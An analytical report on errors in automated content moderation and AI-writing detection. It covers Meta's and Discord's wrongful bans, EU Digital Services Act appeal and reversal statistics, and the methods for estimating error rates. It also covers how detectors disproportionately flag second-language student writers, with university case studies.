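In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy only systems that had consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another recognised a stolen account from a combination of a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. That could help owners like Rodney, if Meta acts against the thief before the account breaks any rules.

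Meta also announced a larger role for AI in appeals. A new support assistant explains why Meta removed a post, describes the options for appeal and tracks what happens next. Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, though press reports often described the change as handing appeals over to AI. Meta's promise could mean either that a person reads every such appeal or that people design the system and look at a small share of cases.

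Camille Hanson's experience, which The New York Times reported in July, makes a careful human review seem unlikely. She and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception without naming a post, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review and all her information would be permanently deleted. A person may still have read the appeal, and Meta's published reply did not concede that the ban was wrong.

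### How to test Meta's defence

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta was also responsible for the older tools, and its appeals process had failed to correct their errors.

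The two percentages have no stated baseline. Suppose staff correctly identify 1,000 violations and make 100 mistakes. If both percentages refer to the same workload, the new tools would correctly identify 1,100 violations and make 87 mistakes, raising precision from 91% to 93%. But if "13% fewer mistakes" is a rate per decision, and Meta uses the tools to make twice as many decisions, total mistakes would rise by 74%. The figures also don't show whether the tools make better decisions about bans, as opposed to individual posts.

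To test the claim, Meta could run the old tools, the new tools and staff on the same random sample of accounts. Independent reviewers would then decide each case without knowing who or what made the original decision. They would need to see the user's explanation and any evidence of hacking. The sample should include bans that nobody appealed and accounts that no system flagged, so that the reviewers could estimate missed violations as well as wrongful bans.

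If 10% of bans by the old tools were wrong, a 13% improvement would reduce that to 8.7%. Reliably detecting that difference would take a sample of roughly 8,000 bans from each system, or fewer if the same accounts went through both. That is feasible for Meta, which disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

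Most of those must be fake accounts, since the total is comparable to Meta's entire user base. Meta would need separate results for each kind of ban, because easy decisions about spam bots would otherwise hide mistakes about parents and gym owners.

### What false positive volume measures

Meta's main published count of its mistakes, false positive volume, estimates how many pieces of permitted content it removes. Meta works it out separately for each kind of violation. If it acts on V items of one kind with precision P, the estimated number of mistakes is:

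V × (1 − P)

Suppose Meta removes 300 million pieces of content as spam with 98% precision and 8 million posts for violence with 75% precision. It would make 6 million mistakes on spam and 2 million on violence, for an overall precision of 97.4%. If Meta applied that average to the violence removals, it would estimate only about 208,000 mistakes there instead of 2 million.

Separate calculations avoid this error, but they need enough samples. When a category has too few, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. An unusually poor filter for a rare violation could therefore look more accurate than it is.

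The measure also counts pieces of content rather than accounts. Ten wrongly removed posts count as ten mistakes whether they belong to ten people or to one person who then loses her account. A ban based on a link to another account might add nothing to the total, because Meta may not have judged any of that user's posts to be a violation. A company could therefore reduce its false positive volume while wrongly banning more people. The measure does not include how long a mistake lasted or whether the user got everything back.

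### The Oversight Board's first decision on a ban

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, published its first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026. The Board upheld the ban on an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

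Meta chose this case, and the user had clearly broken the rules, so the decision does not test how Meta treats innocent users. It does show that Meta, which bans people over harmless pictures, left a credible threat online until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Even then, Meta needed two reviews before it acted.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from users who did not understand why they had been banned or thought the ban was wrong. Many denied ever posting anything like child exploitation. Some said that Meta had also banned their new accounts, because it forbids banned users from returning. A wrongly banned person therefore breaks a rule by trying to come back. The Board did not investigate these complaints individually.

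It did find faults in Meta's rules. One of Meta's pages allowed for a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another only after ten. Instead of temporarily suspending Instagram accounts, Meta only stopped users from broadcasting live, a feature available only to those with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted this user ten times, and each time he could still publish ordinary posts.

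The Board proposed that platforms should:

- tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and keep this information available after a ban
- let users explain in writing why a ban is wrong
- give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially when one violation is enough for a ban
- publish the number of bans, separating those for a single violation from those for accumulated strikes.

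It also warned that an appeal is ineffective if the same automated process reviews the same information again. Whether a different model would do better depends on how many of the first model's errors it also makes.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It still has no authority to hear appeals from banned users. Users in the European Union can take a dispute to an outside body, but its decisions do not bind Meta.

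Meta welcomed the decision and promised to publish its initial responses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta promised to respond within two months. That period ended in early August, and Meta does not appear to have published a substantive response since. In October, Meta was in the news again for banning the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. Meta apologised, according to a Spiegel report cited in Ströbele Romero's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026).

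### Suspending an account before closing it

For serious violations with mitigating circumstances, the Board suggested a long but temporary suspension. For repeated violations on Instagram, it suggested a set period in which the owner could view the account but not post.

The formula for card payments helps explain why a milder penalty can also make people safer. If a missed violation does 90 units of harm and a wrongful permanent ban does 210, Meta should ban only when the probability of a violation exceeds 70%. If a wrongful suspension does 10 units of harm, Meta should suspend when that probability exceeds 10%, provided that the suspension prevents the same harm while it lasts. Meta could therefore act sooner on a credible threat and take more time to decide on a permanent ban.

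Read-only access would be too weak a restriction in some cases. Someone suspected of contacting children should lose messaging immediately, and a convicted abuser should not get the account back when a fixed period ends. But Meta could block an account completely while preserving its contents until an appeal is over. SMEX quotes a Meta help page as warning that the company can't restore accounts disabled for severe violations. Yet Meta restored David's, Lucia's and Ryan's accounts after accusing them of such violations, so it can restore accounts at least while the data still exists.

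### Discord's accidental bans

Discord, a chat service, accidentally banned users for uploading harmless images. Its software, which compares uploads with known harmful material, wrongly flagged images including chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. According to the company's statement in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the system should have paused the user's uploads while an employee reviewed the image. Instead, a bug banned the account and prevented the ban from ending automatically.

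Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May 2026 and another 200 over a weekend in early July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* dates the company's public acknowledgement to 7 July, so the earliest bans may have lasted about two months and the latest a few days. Discord said it had restored all the accounts, but users disputed this in a note attached to its post on X.

Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised publicly (GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*). Once the company had found the fault, it could identify the affected accounts and restore them all at once, without waiting for appeals. Meta would find this harder when its mistakes come from many separate judgements about posts, owners and links. Discord had employees reviewing the flagged images all along, but this did not help the banned users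 because the software never lifted the bans.

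## What appeals reveal about wrongful removals in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people the right to know why an online platform removed their post or closed their account, and to contest the decision without going to court. It has applied in full since February 2024. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These figures don't measure the share of all removals that were mistaken, because most people never contest theirs.

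*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions by eight large platforms and found that software carried out the vast majority automatically. Facebook uses three main kinds of tool, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Rate limits are fixed caps on how quickly an account can post or take other actions. Matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and machine-learning models estimate how likely a new post is to break them. In the first half of 2025, automated tools made 81% of Facebook's post removals in the EU and 97% of its account closures.

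### From a statement of reasons to an outside decision

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says the statement must be clear and specific, and must cite the law or the term of service behind the decision. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that the Act sets no benchmark for how specific the statement must be, so the platforms decide. Platforms also file their statements in a public database, where most entries say only that the user violated the terms and conditions. A user who is told only this has little to dispute in an appeal.

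Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. It may not decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. These rules allow very quick reviews. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from users whose posts or accounts it had acted on. That figure doesn't show how closely anyone read the complaints.

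The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree with a decision or to supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals tools since the Act came into force.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies hear disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts, lost income and reported posts that a platform left online, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Both complaint routes are open to the person who posted something and to the person who reported it, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025)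 explains for advertisements.

| Decision | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | The platform, which must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| Outside dispute (Article 21) | A certified body | Nobody, though platforms must engage in good faith |
| Lawsuit | A court | Both sides |

### What the platforms report

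Facebook's report for January to June 2025 gives separate counts for posts it removed, accounts it closed and reported posts it left up.

| Facebook in the EU | Decisions | Complaints | Reversals | Reversals per complaint | Reversals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35% | 3.3% |
| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23% | 0.8% |
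| Reported posts left up | Not given | 1.94 million | 190,000 | 10% | Unknown |

The last column is approximate because some complaints and reversals concern decisions made before January. Most of the closed accounts were probably fake, which would help explain why so few owners complained.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. The rate was 46% at TikTok, 12% at Snapchat, under 10% at YouTube and 94% at the online shop SHEIN. A seller may win an appeal by sending a missing document, in which case the removal may have been reasonable at the time. The totals can also mix complaints about removals with complaints about posts left up.

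These numbers are only as reliable as the platforms' record-keeping. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they studied. The eight platforms submitted 630 million statements of reasons for their moderation decisions, covering the same six months. Even if all 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's total had concerned these decisions, users would have contested only about 7% of them.

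### Disputes decided outside the platforms

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, made the largest set of outside decisions described here. Its service is free for users. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Many users who complained about Meta's bans in 2025 had been hacked or accused of child exploitation, so the Centre might have had to turn them away even if they were in the EU.

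For each eligible case, the Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and then judges whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging who was right. Of its 10,285 decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

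| Subject of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Platform overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Reported post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The 59% mostly measures missed violations, because nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that the platform had left up. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of those cases, presumably picking posts they thought clearly broke the rules.

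The 52% figure for removed posts is better evidence about wrongful flags. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, about three months after the complaint.

The figure for accounts is much less reliable, because the platforms supplied the content in so few cases. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The other cases may differ a lot from those in which the Centre saw the content. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*). The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but some bans may not be based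 on a post. Most of the eligible suspensions were for breaking account policies, and Meta can close an account because of its links to another. Even then, the platform should have some evidence of the link it could send.

A default decision is of little use to someone who wants an account back. The platform can ignore it, and the Centre still gets no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the Centre the post. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did.

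Defaults probably also inflate the overall results for outside bodies. Maynard reports that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. That figure probably includes defaults, which is a simpler explanation than Maynard's suggestion that stronger cases might be reaching this stage. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its defaults as defeats for the platforms, the share of its decisions against them would rise from 59% to 88%. Outside disputes are also rare. By Maynard's count, users and organisations submitted one for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

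### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Two categories in Facebook's report show how misleading an overturn rate can be.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints | Posts restored | Overturn rate | Restored share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |

Facebook restored the same share of its removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct. Its overturn rates make the cybersecurity enforcement look much worse because users contested fewer than 3% of those removals, compared with 21% of the hateful conduct ones. The actual error rates could be the same or very different, since the table leaves out every mistake that nobody contested.

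An overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform is wrong. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake. If 20% of the wronged users and 2% of the other 95,000 users appeal, the platform receives 1,000 appeals from the first group and 1,900 from the second. Reviewers who judge every case correctly will reverse 1,000 of the 2,900 decisions. The overturn rate is then 34%, although only 5% of the removals were mistakes.

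Now suppose the platform replaces a long form with a single button, and 10% of the users who broke the rules appeal. That adds up to 9,500 hopeless appeals, and the overturn rate falls to under 10%, although the platform is making as many mistakes as before. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of people who do this work, says that one-click appeals attract many users with little chance of success, while longer procedures discourage people from appealing. It also says that deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal, which tends to push the overturn rate above the true error rate, as in the example.

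Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones. Meta's worldwide samples suggest that about 9% of Facebook removals are mistakes. Of the EU posts Facebook removed in the first half of 2025, it restored 3.3% after complaints. If the 9% rate also applied to those posts, and every restoration corrected a real mistake, Facebook restored a little over a third of the posts it had wrongly removed.

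Outsiders can rarely take such a sample, but the social network Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also read 1,000 random posts and found that Bluesky had labelled only 22% of those they considered harmful. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgment, and other readers might judge some posts differently. But the estimates don't rely on complaints, and they cover missed violations as well as wrongful labels.

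### A minimum number of mistakes

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, propose treating successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform admits on appeal that 47,000 removals were wrong, it made at least that many wrongful removals, no matter who appealed or how many other wronged users did not. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no platform data.

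Let D be the number of removals, F the number that were wrong and R the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If each reversal identifies a different wrongful removal, then R can't be larger than F:

R ≤ F, so R/D ≤ F/D

Suppose a platform has declared that it aims to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong. It makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it missed its target. If only a few of the wronged users appealed, the true error rate is even higher. Low participation can therefore hide a missed target, but it can't make a platform that met its target appear to have missed it.

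Reviewers also make mistakes, and some of the 47,000 posts may have deserved removal. If ε is the share of reversals that were themselves mistaken, the number of wrongful removals is at least (1 − ε)R. The platform has still missed its target if:

(1 − ε)R/D > b, or ε < 1 − bD/R

The budget is 30,000 mistakes, so the limit for ε is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals, about 17,000, were mistaken. It doesn't have to wait for every appeal to find this out. If it treats every reversal as correct, it knows it has missed the target once the count passes 30,000, about 64% of the eventual total. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would know after 20% of them.

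The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Every reversal in the count belongs to one of the removals in D, whatever date the reversal came.
- No two reversals concern the same removal.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence as the first, followed the same version of the policy and was no more lenient.
- Apart from the share ε, a successful appeal means that the removal was wrong under the platform's own rules.
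- The platform fixed its target in advance, for this set of removals, and did not derive it from appeals.

Facebook's complaint figures fail the first of these because they mix decisions from different periods. Meta does publish one figure for a fixed set of decisions, reporting that it later reversed 4.1% of the automated actions on Facebook and Instagram from the first half of 2025. But that figure includes reversals for any reason, and Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

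Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated tools were, but not to commit to a level of accuracy beforehand. The Act doesn't define accuracy either. A platform may measure it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and could then improve its score by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that platforms publish a target in advance, along with the counts needed to test it. They acknowledge that platforms would be tempted to choose a very lenient target, and suggest requiring platforms to publish the one they use internally.

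An audit of a random sample can't replace a target. Suppose an audit shows, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than 6% of removals were wrong. If the platform then reverses 7% of removals on appeal, either the audit was wrong or one of the assumptions about appeals failed. When the assumptions hold, reversals will exceed the audit's limit at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. If moderation got worse and the audit measured it properly, the limit would rise above 6%.

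The same method gives a minimum for missed violations. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and later accepts 140,000 reports about others it had wrongly left up, it initially caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, and could not have met a 95% target. This calculation works only if the million includes the violating posts that the platform removed by every other route.

The minimum for wrongful removals leaves out mistakes that are corrected because the user supplied new evidence, which matter a great deal to atypical legitimate users. For example, an event promoter may need to explain that the weapons in his photographs are toys. If the reviewer restores the post because of his explanation, the reversal doesn't count under the paper's definition. If Meta gave users more room to explain themselves, as the Commission wants, more of its reversals would probably be left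 out. The method also takes the platform's rules as given, as Meta's own estimates of precision do, so it can't detect a rule that is too broad.

### People who do not appeal

Using appeals to find wrongful removals gives less protection to users who don't appeal, though their silence can't cause a false alarm. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. If 30% of the wronged users appeal in one language and 5% in the other, reviewers who make no mistakes will restore 300 posts in the first and 50 in the second. Moderation in the second language would then appear more accurate because fewer removals were reversed.

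Meta's figures for individual languages are hard to interpret. The share of automated actions on Facebook content that Meta later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 6.0% in Romanian and 23.1% in Italian. Facebook's software may make more mistakes in Italian than in Romanian, or Italian speakers may be more likely to complain. Checking a random sample of automated actions in each language would distinguish between these explanations.

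Some wronged users may not know they have anything to contest. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reviews research showing that many people learn a platform has rules only when they break one, often by accident. Other studies in her review found that moderation falls disproportionately on marginalised users, partly because automated tools miss social and political context. They also found that platforms offer few ways to challenge moderation decisions. Her own research consisted of workshops with 33 professionals, so it doesn't measure how often users appeal.

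Others know about appeals but expect to lose. TSPA reports that users in experiments and focus groups often said they wanted to give more context, but that many were put off by the difficulty of writing a convincing argument and doubted that anyone would listen. In a large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal and found that none made people see a moderation decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal.

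These studies suggest why people don't appeal, but they don't show how many users with wrongly removed posts fail to do so. A platform could estimate that number by checking a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. It could also ask the users whose posts were wrongly removed why they hadn't appealed.

Under the Act, platforms may issue a warning and then temporarily stop handling complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. Platforms need some defence against people who contest everything, but repeated failed complaints don't always indicate abuse. A legitimate user will also build up a long record of them if her videos keep resembling violations and reviewers keep repeating the software's mistake.

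### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argue that people should have an individual right to contest important decisions made by AI. They model this right on due process and want it to exist alongside rules that govern whole systems. The EU's data protection law already contains such a right for some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by how precisely the law spells out the procedure and by whether it also gives people substantive rights, which limit what the decision-maker may decide.

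The Digital Services Act gives users strong procedural rights but much weaker substantive ones. Users are entitled to reasons for a decision, and they can complain to the platform and take the case to an outside body, but the platforms write most of the rules in dispute. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own terms and conditions. A user can usually argue that the platform misapplied its rule, but has much less scope to argue that the rule itself is unreasonable.

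The best argument for an individual right to appeal is that the user often knows something the software doesn't, such as how old the person in a picture is or whether a weapon is a toy. No statistical check of the whole system would supply that fact. The main argument against relying on appeals is that they leave the people who were wronged to get the mistakes corrected, and according to the figures above, most users never contest a decision.

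When a user wins an appeal against a matching tool, the platform could also help people who never appealed by correcting the entry that caused the mistake and restoring every other post that entry removed. Discord said it did something similar for the accounts its bug had banned. Meta says it re-reviews an entry when the appeals or reversals linked to it look abnormal, but does not say in its report whether it then restores the posts of people who never appealed.

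## Students accused by AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors are machine-learning models that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Their use on students' essays spread in 2023, when Turnitin added one to its widely used plagiarism checker. They are meant to catch students who hand in AI-written work where the rules forbid it, but they judge a text by how closely its wording resembles an AI model's. A student who naturally writes that way can face an accusation with little evidence to offer in their defense.

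### How predictable wording becomes suspicious

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, and it usually chooses one of the likelier ones. A detector can run a similar model over a finished essay and work out how likely each of the writer's words was, given the words before it. A measure called perplexity sums this up for a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | earlier words))

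A text's perplexity is 10 if a language model assigns every word a probability of 1 in 10, and 40 if it assigns every word 1 in 40. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, so the simplest detectors flag text that is too predictable.

People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler sentences, which makes their words easier to predict. Mistakes make the text harder to predict, because a language model assigns a low probability to a misspelt word. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that mistakes had a larger effect in Czech, which has complicated word forms. Essays by learners of Czech were less predictable than essays by native schoolchildren, whereas in English the learners' essays were more predictable.

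Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing instead of calculating perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that these detectors also respond largely to how typical a text is, and that this limits how far any design can remove the bias. But Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations between predictability and the scores of the detectors they tested.

### The 2023 experiment

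Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, so a teacher who ran all seven and trusted any positive result would have wrongly accused almost every writer.

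The two groups differed in age and essay topic as well as first language, so the researchers also had ChatGPT reword the essays. The share flagged fell to 12% for the TOEFL essays when ChatGPT made their word choices more like a native speaker's, and rose to 57% for the American essays when it simplified their wording. This is good evidence that word choice drove the results, although ChatGPT had by then written part of every essay.

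An honest student could also have avoided a wrongful flag by using AI, and dishonest students could use the same method to avoid detection. The detectors caught up to 100% of college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT had rewritten them in more literary language.

The experiment was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to current products.

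### Whether the language gap persists

Al Ali and colleagues tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, and predictability did not explain its mistakes. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, reports that its version 5.0 flagged no essays in either group. These essays have been public since 2023, so a developer could tune a product to them. Even without tuning, a detector that wrongly flags about 3% of essays could still flag none of 91.

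| Detector | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged | American essays wrongly flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, 2023 | 61% | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme | 23% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| GPTZero 5.0 | 0% | 0% | GPTZero |

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, examined sixteen detectors and found that they labelled learners' essays as AI-written more often. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that part of this gap may come from the conditions learners usually write in. If a strict format makes anyone's prose look more machine-like, and learners write to strict formats more often, comparing the two groups will make an effect of the format look like an effect of the learners' language.

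*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) held author and content constant by comparing academic manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT was in wide use, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%, so the detectors were reacting to style. The comparison included no native writers, so it does not measure the gap in false positive rates between native and non-native writers.

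Detector companies report much smaller gaps. Pangram gives its false positive rate as 0.032% on second-language writing and 0.01% in general. It also cites Turnitin's false positive rates on texts of more than 300 words, which were 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers.

The language gap therefore persists in some detectors, including at least one recent commercial product, but not in all. Most of the evidence that the best products have nearly closed it comes from the companies that sell them.

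### Shorter texts, more mistakes

Independent tests do support the claim that some detectors rarely flag human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. These are some of the false positive rates:

| Human-written text | Average length | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
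|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | Under 50 words | 1.9% | Not compared | 3.0% |

A short text gives a detector less evidence, so a paragraph-long answer is riskier for an honest student than a full essay. RoBERTa, an open-source detector in the same test, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human text, depending on the genre. The researchers chose the thresholds for the full passages using the same texts they then tested, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. They also included no student essays and did not report results by the writers' first language.

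How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how many students use AI. According to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026), Turnitin found that 53.6% of Australian submissions contained some AI use and 10% were more than 80% AI-written. Those figures come from the company's own software, and some of the use was presumably allowed, but they suggest a far higher base rate of violations than in card fraud.

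Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, or 9 essays, then 91% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If it wrongly flags 23%, as Plagramme did with the TOEFL essays, or 207 essays, then 30% of the essays it flags are AI-written. The same score may therefore be good evidence against one student and poor evidence against another.

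### Six thousand referrals in Australia

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports these figures from internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation and that AI was involved in about half of the confirmed breaches.

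These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals were related to AI, the other 10% could account for half of the confirmed breaches only if the university confirmed at most 20% of all referrals. It dismissed 25%, so either more than half ended in some other way or the 90% figure is too high. The university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

The university said that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The ABC's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both could be true if staff opened cases based only on a report and the university later dropped them, but an accusation can do harm before it is dropped. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and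 she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position.

The university abandoned the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis (2026) calculated in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* that a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 1,485 wrongful flags among the 148,547 pieces of work the university checked in one term. The true number would be somewhat lower, because some of that work was AI-written and could not be wrongly flagged.

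Davis also reported that a third of its hearings about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. Many accusations therefore reached a hearing without enough evidence, though this does not prove that those students were innocent. Some staff objected to losing the detector, and *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's website, complained that the change came without warning in the middle of a semester, when unauthorised AI use was already substantial, particularly in online courses. Other American universities have turned away from detectors too, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

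### Proving that you wrote it

In a plagiarism case, the university can show the student the passage she allegedly copied, and she can dispute the match. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) points out that an AI detector provides no such source, which leaves an innocent student with nothing specific to refute. Goldbach founded a plagiarism-detection business and now argues for assessing how students develop and defend their work. When a paramedic student in Australia asked for more evidence than a report marking 84% of his essay as AI-written, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

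An accused student can offer notes and drafts as evidence of how her argument developed, and a version history can show when she added, moved or deleted each passage. An essay that grew over two weeks, with false starts and corrections, is much more likely to be her own than one that appeared in a single paste. But a patient cheat could retype an AI's essay in stages, and an honest student may have written hers in another program and pasted it in. Students who didn't expect an accusation may also have kept no drafts, so a missing history is weak evidence of cheating.

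Some requests for proof go too far. Australian Catholic University asked students for their internet search histories as well as their notes, a practice it says it has ended. A search history exposes a lot of unrelated private activity and still can't rule out the use of AI on another device.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, places the burden of proof on the university. The OIA's *Casework note* says a university should tell the student what it suspects and why, share the detector's report, and ask for notes or drafts. The university should also consider whether its suspicion is biased against a student who is disabled or writing in a second language.

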